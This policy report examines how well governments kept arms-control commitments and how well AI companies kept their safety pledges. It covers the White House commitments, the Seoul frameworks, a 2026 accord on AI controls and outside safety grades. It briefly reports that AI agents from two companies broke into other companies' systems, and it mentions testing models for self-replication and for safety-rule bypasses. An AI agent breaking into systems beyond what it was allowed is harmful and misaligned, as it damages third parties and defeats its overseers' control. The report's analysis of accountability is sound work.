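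The members have also made it easier to take part. Under a "step-by-step" approach promoted by Japan, a country can start with the forms it can complete and add the others later. This may help a small ministry submit its first declaration, which Feakes thinks is the hardest. However, CBW Events points out that simpler forms might attract more countries but make the information less valuable. Some of the recent rise may therefore come from declarations that contain fairly little information.

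The original shortfall, the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification, has still not been fixed. Governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A new working group has been meeting since 2023 and must report to a conference in 2027. By the second day of its August 2026 session, 90.6% of the text of its draft report was provisionally agreed, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), although Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions.

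The remaining 9.4% could still block the report, because the group decides by consensus. The members' annual meeting in December 2025 was scheduled for three days. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), it closed on the first day without the members agreeing on a programme of work or rules of procedure.

### Can members review themselves by consensus?

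The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 members. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament, and the others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The members meet about every five years to review progress. In 2010 they adopted a plan with 64 actions, of which 22 concern disarmament, 24 the spread of nuclear weapons and 18 the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The treaty is legally binding, but the plan is a political promise, and many of its actions only "encourage" countries to do something.

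Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reviewed the plan action by action, found that progress on disarmament lagged far behind progress on preventing the spread of weapons and on nuclear energy. Much of the text on those two subjects called for countries to keep supporting rules and programmes they already supported. The disarmament actions called for five governments to give up something they valued, but set no dates or numbers for the cuts.

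Even the successes on disarmament are hard to credit to the plan. The United States and Russia promised in one action to bring into force a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, and they later met its limits on time. But they had signed the treaty in April 2010, a month before the conference adopted the plan. The five nuclear powers promised in another action to report in 2014 on what they had done. All five did so, but China gave no figure for its warheads, so the action counts as complete only if a report need not state the size of the arsenal.

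The members also agreed in 2010 that a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction should meet in 2012. The conference did not take place, and a dispute over how to convene it prevented agreement at the 2015 review. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document because of passages on the nuclear power plant its forces had occupied in Ukraine.

The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May, the third in a row that failed to agree on an outcome document. Its president had written four versions, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The final text would have reaffirmed the promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted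 on including.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also puts the conflict over Iran first among the reasons the document failed, but suggests that another issue might have prevented agreement on it anyway. The conference president then asked for agreement only on improving the review process, and Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that he called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

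Each NPT member can veto a conclusion about its own conduct, which a NATO member under review cannot do alone. The governments that most need criticism can therefore keep it out of the final document. One disagreement can also block the whole assessment, including the parts that nobody disputes. Since 2010, the members have not adopted any agreed finding on how much of the action plan they have carried out.

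The plan did not lapse when the conferences failed, and disarmament groups can still cite it. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes strong rhetorical support for the treaty at the 2026 meeting but weak follow-through. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, so he is not a neutral judge, but the governments have produced no agreed assessment to compare with his.

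### Pledges that governments wrote themselves

President Barack Obama took a different approach to nuclear security, the work of keeping uranium and plutonium away from thieves and terrorists. At the first Nuclear Security Summit, in Washington in April 2010, each government could announce its own targets and did not have to agree to a common list. Three more summits followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

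Thirty leaders made 67 national pledges at the first Nuclear Security Summit (NSS). Two private groups in Washington, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, tracked the results. Governments had completed about 60%, or 40 pledges, after one year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report on Status of NSS Commitments* (2011), and about 80%, or 54 pledges, after two, according to its *New Report Finds NSS Process on Track, But More Work To Do*. They made most of this progress in the first year, a fast start like the Pentagon's on its nuclear reviews.

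This is one of the best completion rates for voluntary promises in security policy, and outsiders could confirm some of the actions for themselves, such as ratifying a treaty or shipping uranium abroad. Better guards and locks are harder to confirm because governments keep the details secret.

Completion rates may be inflated by promises that were easy to keep. Cann (2012) reports in *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* that some pledges were complete before the summit began. Britain, for instance, received credit for ratifying a convention on nuclear terrorism in September 2009, seven months earlier. Such a pledge raises the completion rate but cannot have caused the action.

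Cann thinks the momentum of the summits helped governments fulfil many of the other pledges, and she cites the removal of all highly enriched uranium from Chile as an important example of a pledge kept. But that uranium left in March 2010, a few weeks before the leaders met. As with the currency restrictions that governments lifted before signing, the timing doesn't rule out an effect, since Obama had announced the summit a year earlier.

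One could allow for the objection by leaving out every pledge that was complete before the summit. If there were ten of these (an invented figure), governments would have completed 44 of the remaining 57, or 77%, so the rate would barely change. It is harder to allow for work that was already planned and funded, because nobody outside the governments is likely to know how many of the 44 pledges that describes.

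Kelsey Davenport, who worked on the 2012 assessment, said that the pledges "were never meant to be comprehensive". A country could fulfil its pledge by hosting a training centre and still leave a store of uranium poorly guarded. The U.S.-Korea Institute's *2014 Nuclear Security Summit Must Focus On Building an International Nuclear Security* (2013) reports that by 2013 the two groups behind the assessment had concluded that the mainly national efforts were inadequate and called for an international system to connect them.

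Participation grew, and by March 2016 all 53 countries involved had made at least one pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016). A later report by the association and a coalition of campaign groups counted more than 935 actions over the four summits, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. These are actions taken, so calculating a completion rate would also require knowing how many were promised.

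The summits gave leaders a date when they would have to face each other again. This unusually direct pressure probably explains part of the high completion rate, but it ended with the summits. In 2016 the two groups warned that governments might stop making regular pledges once they had no more meetings to prepare for. Russia, which has more weapons-usable nuclear material than any other country, had already stayed away from the last summit.

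### Reviews by invitation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends experts to review how a nuclear power plant operates, but only if the country asks. The team, drawn from several countries, compares the plant's operation with the agency's safety standards and lists the gaps. These reviews cover accidents rather than theft, which was the subject of the summits. According to an IAEA brochure, the host and the agency agree beforehand which areas the team will examine.

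About 18 months later, three to five members of the team return to see what the plant has done. Across 35 of these visits between 2012 and 2018, more than 95% of the findings were "resolved or in satisfactory progress", according to the IAEA.

This figure has a better basis than most because foreign experts return to the site and judge each finding. But it combines finished and unfinished work. The agency could report 95% even if its experts had confirmed a complete fix for only half of the findings and good progress on the rest. The share fixed after 18 months must therefore have been lower, but the combined figure doesn't show by how much.

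Reviews are also optional, so a government that asks for one has usually decided that it wants to find problems. The plants in the sample are therefore likely to be run by people who would act on advice from almost anyone. These operators also have a strong reason to fix problems, since a serious accident could destroy the plant and the company. More governments asked for reviews after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, just as NATO members spent more after Russia invaded Ukraine.

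Embarrassment seems to play a smaller part. At first, only the IAEA, the plant's operator and the national regulator receive the report. This restriction ends after 90 days unless the host country asks to keep it, according to the agency's *What happens after an OSART mission?* Many hosts publish their reports. Plant managers may be more willing to show reviewers the worst parts of the plant if the findings are not made public immediately, but the public may never hear about the findings that remain open.

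The reviews may be a very good way to help operators who want help. But the 95% figure is weak evidence of what would happen if the agency reviewed every plant in the world, including those whose owners would rather not be reviewed.

### Chemical weapons, eleven years late

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. Members that had chemical weapons had to declare them and destroy them by April 2007, and could ask for up to five more years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the treaty created, sends inspectors to the destruction plants to watch the work and verify the quantities destroyed.

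The United States and Russia, which had declared more than 90% of the world's known chemical weapons, both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline for destroying them in April 2012, as did Libya. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its weapons and Russia about 60%. The treaty allows its members to suspend a country's rights or take a serious case to the United Nations, but the members did neither. In December 2011, over Iran's objection, they had decided that late countries should name a new completion date, report regularly on progress and receive visits.

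Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that its members declared. The members had accepted later deadlines but never reduced the amount to be destroyed, so the gap was fully closed, though very late.

A penalty, such as suspending a country's vote at the OPCW, would not easily have removed the causes of these delays. Russia was short of money in the early years, and the United States and other countries paid for part of its programme. In Kentucky and Colorado, residents objected to burning the weapons near their homes, and Congress made the army look for other methods.

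Both countries also had their own reasons to finish. The weapons were old, dangerous to store and of little military use. In 1985, eight years before governments signed the convention, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. The convention looks like another case of countries promising what they already intended to do, although having both countries in the same treaty probably made it harder for either to change its mind halfway through.

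### What did the inspectors add?

The biological and chemical weapons conventions each ban a whole class of weapons, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. After almost 40 years, about 60% of the biological convention's members submit their forms, while every weapon declared under the chemical convention has been destroyed. Comparing these results cannot show how much of the difference came from inspection, because filling in a form and burning nerve agent are different tasks, and the countries with chemical stockpiles included two of the most capable in the world.

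The inspectors' clearest contribution was to make it very difficult for a government that had missed its deadline to claim that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. Nobody verifies the biological declarations in this way, which is why the Soviet forms could look satisfactory. Everyone also accepted the figure for how much of the chemical stockpile was left to destroy, so each year's meeting could focus on the delay instead of arguing about whether there was one.

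Inspections did not make countries act on time, and they worked best on what countries had chosen to declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and inspectors verified the destruction of the stocks it declared. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Inspectors had spent years asking about omissions in Syria's declaration without getting satisfactory answers.

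In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, one of the few real penalties in this field. Bashar al-Assad's government still did not give a full account of its chemical weapons. OPCW teams began to get better access in 2025, after rebels overthrew him and the new authorities promised to cooperate.

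## Have AI companies done what they promised governments?

AI companies have made three prominent sets of promises to governments: eight commitments to the White House in 2023, a promise in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and an accord with President Trump in September 2026. International inspectors have no right to enter AI companies, as they do chemical weapons plants, so outsiders mostly depend on what the companies publish. Those publications suggest that the companies did about half of what they promised in 2023. Of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul or later, 12 had published a framework by the end of 2025, but it is much harder to tell whether they follow those frameworks.

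### About half, as far as anyone can see

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

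| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Have testers attack their models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and each other | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their tests | 64% |
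| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Use AI on major social problems and educate the public | 35% |

On average, companies met 52% to 54% of the indicators, depending on the version of the study. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 (83%). Apple did worst, meeting four (13%), but it had only had about five months to act.

Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments. The commitments include protecting children, for example, but don't define what would be enough. The researchers scored such cases fairly generously. Meta earned the point for working with child-protection groups, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation impossible to detect.

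Securing model weights has the lowest score, which Wang and colleagues give as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed in the text among 11 companies with a score of zero but has all three available points in the tables. If Palantir scored zero, the companies earned eight of a possible 48 points, which is 17%.

A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so actual security may be better than 17% suggests. However, each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so companies can disclose something, such as a rule limiting which staff can access the weights. The commitment also made little sense for signatories that hardly develop models of their own.

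Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A reward only works if people know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to advertise it, and a failure to disclose is harder to excuse here than for other promises.

Some of the high scores are misleading. The 92% for marking AI-generated content includes full credit for eight companies that had nothing to mark because they made no audio or image models. Leaving out those eight scores lowers the overall average only to about 50%, because the eight companies that did make such models also scored well, at 84%.

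The companies otherwise did best on promises that suited them or required little. All 16 described what their models can do, which they also do to sell them. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum on safety, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly, and only they could show that they had tested for every danger on the White House list. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, although the low score for rewards doesn't fit it well, since a modest reward scheme is cheap for a large company.

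### Did the White House promise change anything?

Wang and her co-authors cannot show what the companies would have done without the promise. They did not score companies that had promised nothing, or the signatories' behavior before July 2023. A company that tested its models in 2022 and kept testing them would earn the same points as one that started because of its promise to the White House.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments, which would be a selection effect.

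They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored 74% on average and the other companies 41%. But the first seven signatories were the forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored 37%. Comparing early signatories with later ones is therefore almost the same as comparing forum members with non-members, and neither comparison can separate the effect of signing early or joining the forum from the effect of being a large, well-funded developer.

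The commitments also had a narrow scope. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company could therefore argue that the commitments did not cover a less powerful model. The researchers instead scored each company on its leading model. This is a sensible way to learn what companies do, but some of the zeros may not be broken promises.

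Earlier checks reached similar conclusions with less data. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 investigation by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the first seven signatories what they had done and received six replies. She found progress on red-teaming and on marking AI content, but less evidence of it on sharing information, rewarding outsiders or reporting to the public.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report some flaws, but not ways to make a model ignore its safety rules. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested its models' ability to carry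 out cyberattacks on their own, which could be an early sign of the same danger.

According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models altogether. A few months later, Wang and her co-authors gave OpenAI full marks for rewards. OpenAI may have since widened the programme, or the researchers may have applied a looser test. The promise is worded so vaguely that two careful people can look at the same programme and disagree about whether the company has kept it.

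### A deadline in Paris

The Seoul commitments were more specific. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next international AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how it would keep the risks below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

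Some signatories had already done the main thing they promised. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, according to *Published company policies* by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks these documents. Britain had similarly received credit at the first nuclear summit for a treaty it had ratified months earlier.

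Four more companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added new names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The table shows where all 20 companies stood in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What they had published | The original 16 | The four that joined later |
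|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM's summary of how it already governed its AI included no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices such as phones. The count of 12 appears to be the latest complete one, so the total for late 2026 may be higher.

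The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the original 16 companies at the deadline. It said in a press release (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Six got an F, the lowest grade, and were probably the same six that still had no full framework ten months later.

A company could meet the deadline and still miss part of the promise. Midas counted Meta among the ten, although Meta had published a framework about a week before the summit. It also counted xAI, whose framework appears only as a draft in an older version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Together, the two trackers imply that between seven and nine of the original 16 companies published a finished framework on time. They also imply that xAI and perhaps one or two others finished late, and that six had not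 published a full framework by the end of 2025.

The promise probably caused some of this publishing. METR's first report on such policies, in August 2024, covered three. By December 2025 there were 12, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all 12 came from companies that had signed. Meta published its policy and Google updated its own in the last week or so before the summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered, much as the nuclear summits gave governments a date to prepare for.

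It is less clear whether the voluntary commitments led to later improvements, because laws requiring frameworks were coming in Europe and California. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, reports in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that five of them published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. A company that updated its framework in 2026 may have been preparing for the law more than keeping a promise from 2024.

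### Is a published framework a kept promise?

In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to publish a framework, which was the easy part. They also agreed to follow it, to give people the responsibility and resources to do so, and to be open with the public about how they were implementing it.

Some frameworks did not contain everything the companies had promised. Of the 12 that METR compared, nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six, those of Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, contained all three. Anthropic withdrew part of its pause commitment soon after this comparison, in February 2026. The frameworks without capability thresholds did not necessarily fall short on thresholds, because the Seoul text also allowed companies to define them in other ways, such as by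 estimating risk directly.

Some frameworks also included conditions that made them hard to break. In early 2025, Meta promised to secure a dangerous model as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company that decides a safeguard is too expensive can leave it out and still claim to have kept its word. Google wrote that it might adopt its protocols only if other companies adopted similar ones. That condition is easier to defend, because some safeguards do little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them, but it lets every company wait for the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 frameworks and found wording too vague to tell whether companies had kept their commitments.

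Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. Anthropic's framework had gone through nine versions by the autumn of 2026, five of them that year. The Seoul text allows changes if a company explains them publicly, and a policy written in 2023 would be badly out of date by now. Anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its framework when it released a particular model first has to find the version that applied that day.

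### The argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute about the Seoul commitments concerned a late safety report. In March 2025, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing a model card, the document where developers usually describe a model's tests and limits. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card in mid-April, and critics complained that it included little about the tests.

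In August 2025, a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by outside testers, among them the UK government's AI Security Institute.

A delay of about three weeks is hard to call a clear breach of the commitments. The signatories promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", but the text doesn't say that the report has to appear on the day of release. They also promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, were involved in assessing risks, though they could keep sensitive details private. The delay still defeated much of the purpose of reporting, because people were using the model before they could read about its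 dangers, and labelling a release experimental doesn't prevent misuse.

Google remedied the missing report by the definitions used for defence and arms control, though late and perhaps incompletely. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether that was good enough. The Soviet Union and the United States had regular talks in which to argue about the radar near Krasnoyarsk, while critics of Google could only write letters.

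The episode also shows that a good score can quickly go out of date. Wang and colleagues gave Google 86% for public reporting, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. Less than three months later, Google released its next major model without a report.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

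- controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company acts on them

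The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", Hindustan Times reports in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories accepted that the accord's measures might later become law and said they considered the controls critical either way, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

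The accord calls for more checking than the Seoul commitments, but none of its four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop developing or releasing a model. Companies could carry out all four layers perfectly and still release a model that, under the Seoul commitments, they would have had to hold back.

Six companies signed this time, fewer than in 2023. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had signed in 2023. All of the new signatories except xAI had also signed in 2023, and those five averaged 71% in the study by Wang and her co-authors, well above the overall average. If the accord turns out to have a good record, part of the reason may be that it began with companies that were already doing more.

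The accord also includes some measures that were already under way. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic's framework included commitments to third-party audits, so an Anthropic audit next year would not by itself show that the accord had worked. The same report found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI sometimes lacked truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Adding these would be better evidence that the accord had worked. The companies also had other reasons to want stronger controls, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

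By early October 2026 the accord was about a week old. Choosing an auditor and examining a company's controls takes much longer, so anything the signatories had announced by then would be a statement of intent, not evidence that the controls worked.

### Who checks the auditors?

In 2023 nobody was responsible for monitoring whether companies kept their promises or for telling the public what they had done. The accord partly fixes the lack of monitoring. An outside auditor can look at internal records that Wang and her co-authors never saw and could check, for example, whether a company that says nothing about its model weights protects them well.

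But the auditor checks a company's controls, which is not quite the same as checking whether the company has kept the accord. If a signatory never appointed an auditor, or gave its auditor little access, no other body named in the accord would be responsible for noticing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could pass an audit after very different examinations, and an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

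The accord does even less about the second problem. The findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the accord, as reported, does not require anyone to publish them. Three of the four layers are inside the company, like the Pentagon groups that approved closing their own department's nuclear recommendations. Outsiders could judge those closures only because GAO checked them and published its findings.

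Wang and her co-authors recommended that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, listing what they had done about each part and what they would have done anyway. Nothing in the accord prevents the six signatories from doing that by spring 2027. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without saying how it would work. A committee that could read the audits and publish a summary would supply most of what has been missing since 2023.

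## Do AI companies fix the gaps that outside graders name?

Wang and her co-authors graded each company only once, so their scores cannot show whether any company acted on the results. Two other groups have graded AI companies several times, which allows a rough comparison of each company before and after it was criticised. Between the two latest editions of the broader index, companies followed very little of the graders' advice, and seven of the eight scored lower in the later edition.

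The companies never promised to do most of what the graders advise, so ignoring the advice doesn't usually break a commitment. Some companies reject the graders' standard altogether. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the French developer Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told the news agency AFP that the grading didn't suit the way it develops models. Mistral's missing safety framework is a shortfall because the company promised in Seoul to publish one, but a low grade from a reviewer that the company rejects is not strictly a shortfall.

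### Eight companies, graded twice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, graded eight companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded the same eight and Mistral. For each edition, the institute's staff collect public documents and send the companies a survey. Outside experts then give each company a letter grade in six domains, such as risk assessment. The institute averages the grades on a scale where a C is worth 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0.

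| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

The average score fell from about 1.56 to 1.39. About 70% of the lost points came from xAI and DeepSeek, while the scores of the three leaders hardly changed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives OpenAI's new grade as a C, down from a C+ in December. But OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, and the July report gives its grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

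Differences this small could easily come from the reviewers. Six of the eight December reviewers stayed for July, one new reviewer joined, and all of them could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them gives Anthropic a B- instead of a B, its overall score drops by about 0.01, which matches Anthropic's actual drop.

In July the Future of Life Institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to its existing 35. Both are in the current harms domain, where four of the eight companies' grades rose and only Meta's and DeepSeek's fell. The new indicators therefore explain little of the general decline. Lower grades were more common in risk assessment and information sharing, where six of the eight companies' grades fell.

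The reviewers may also have become stricter. DeepSeek lost more than half of its score, although it had published hardly anything new for them to judge. For the July edition, the institute gave the reviewers a guide to recent US state laws. It told them to use their own judgement, but the guide may still have raised their expectations.

Some of the larger score changes coincide with a company starting or stopping its survey responses. A company earns credit for answering and gives the reviewers evidence they might not find elsewhere. xAI stopped answering and lost 0.52 points, while Meta, which had not answered in December, began answering and gained 0.22. Meta's grade rose in four of the six domains, so some of its improvement is probably real, but its survey answers may have helped in several of those four.

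### What became of the December advice?

In December the Future of Life Institute also advised each company on how to improve its score "with relatively modest effort". The table sorts the main advice by what the reviewers wrote in July. "Partly done" means they saw some progress, and "repeated" means they gave much the same advice again. "Dropped" means the reviewers no longer included the advice in their recommendations and didn't credit the company in their findings with following it.

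| December advice | Done | Partly done | Repeated | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the institute's survey | Meta | – | – | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Do better on safety benchmarks | – | Alibaba, Z.ai | – | DeepSeek |
| Make testing more rigorous or independent | – | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | Google, xAI | – |
| Take extreme risks more seriously | – | Meta | – | – |
| Make risk thresholds measurable or binding | – | – | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | – |
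| Publish a safety framework | – | – | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | – |
| Publish a whistleblower policy | – | – | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | – |
| Strengthen internal oversight | – | – | Meta | – |
| Bring lobbying into line with safety promises | – | – | Google, OpenAI | – |
| Do more to prevent psychological harm to users | – | – | – | Google, OpenAI |
| Allow more testing before release | – | – | – | xAI |
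| Sign the EU's code of practice for AI | – | – | – | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai |

Of these 32 recommendations, companies fully followed one and made some progress on six. The reviewers repeated 15 in their July list and left out the other ten. Counting every recommendation missing from the July list as fixed would give 17 out of 32, or 53%. The Pentagon's list of priority recommendations similarly shrank partly because GAO removed items from it.

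The Future of Life Institute sometimes dropped a recommendation although the problem remained. In July it no longer advised OpenAI and Google to do more to prevent psychological harm, but its reviewers still cited lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to users' deaths. The institute had moved the subject to a new indicator in its index, which covers serious incidents.

The "partly done" labels involve some judgement. For example, the July reviewers praised Anthropic's tests for dangerous behaviour, but one reviewer noted that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The reviewers also credited Meta with running more tests of its own and allowing more by outsiders, although it still didn't test whether its models could manipulate people.

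Companies had only six months to act between the December advice and the institute's 3 June cut-off for evidence. Recommendations that take years to carry out are normally not completed that soon, and few of GAO's newest ones had been either. Delay is harder to excuse for a whistleblower policy, which a company could write in a few weeks.

### Cheap to write, costly to keep

The one piece of advice that a company fully followed, to answer the institute's survey, was also among the easiest. The July survey has 35 questions, and answering them takes some staff time and a willingness to see the answers published. Anthropic made a similarly easy fix. By December it had promised to publish its whistleblower policy soon, and by July it had done so.

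But other gaps that were easy to fix stayed open. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published a whistleblower policy, and xAI stopped answering the survey. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies work under binding national rules and make fewer voluntary commitments, so they may lose little reputation by ignoring an American grader. That cannot explain why xAI stopped, since the company is American and had answered the previous surveys.

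The three Chinese companies also provide a very small test of whether a promise helps. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its other name, Zhipu AI, had promised to publish a safety framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. By July 2026 none of the three had published a framework.

Following the advice on thresholds takes almost no work at first, because the company only has to write a number into its safety framework. But that number may later force the company to delay a valuable model or pay for safeguards that its rivals do without. These losses are part of C, the cost of the fix in the earlier decision rule. All four companies that received this advice in December received much the same advice again in July.

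Companies probably also lack some of the technical knowledge needed to choose a sensible number, since nobody has much experience measuring how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. But at least one company, Google DeepMind, had a number and removed it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares two versions of the company's framework. The older one defined a threshold as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020–2024. The newer one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

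Some fixes also cost money. According to the July index, no company had run human uplift trials on the models under review. These trials measure how much an AI model improves people's ability to do something harmful. Outside testing before employees use a model would take time. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished their tests only after OpenAI's own employees had been using the model widely.

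### How much could companies copy from each other?

Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, wrote the comparison of Google's frameworks. They scored all 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it addressed to the highest standard. Saying that the company "will" do something scored higher than saying it "may".

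The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. These scores are low, but the scale is deliberately demanding because it draws on aviation, which had decades of accidents to learn from. Comparing the companies with each other is therefore more useful than judging them by their absolute scores.

Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company earned on each criterion. A company that matched all of these scores would get 54% overall, three times the median. The combined score can be this high because companies do well on different criteria. For example, if one company scores 50% on audits and zero on security, and another does the reverse, each averages 25%, but a company that matched the better score on both would average 50%.

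| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice from every company |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, advises and checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

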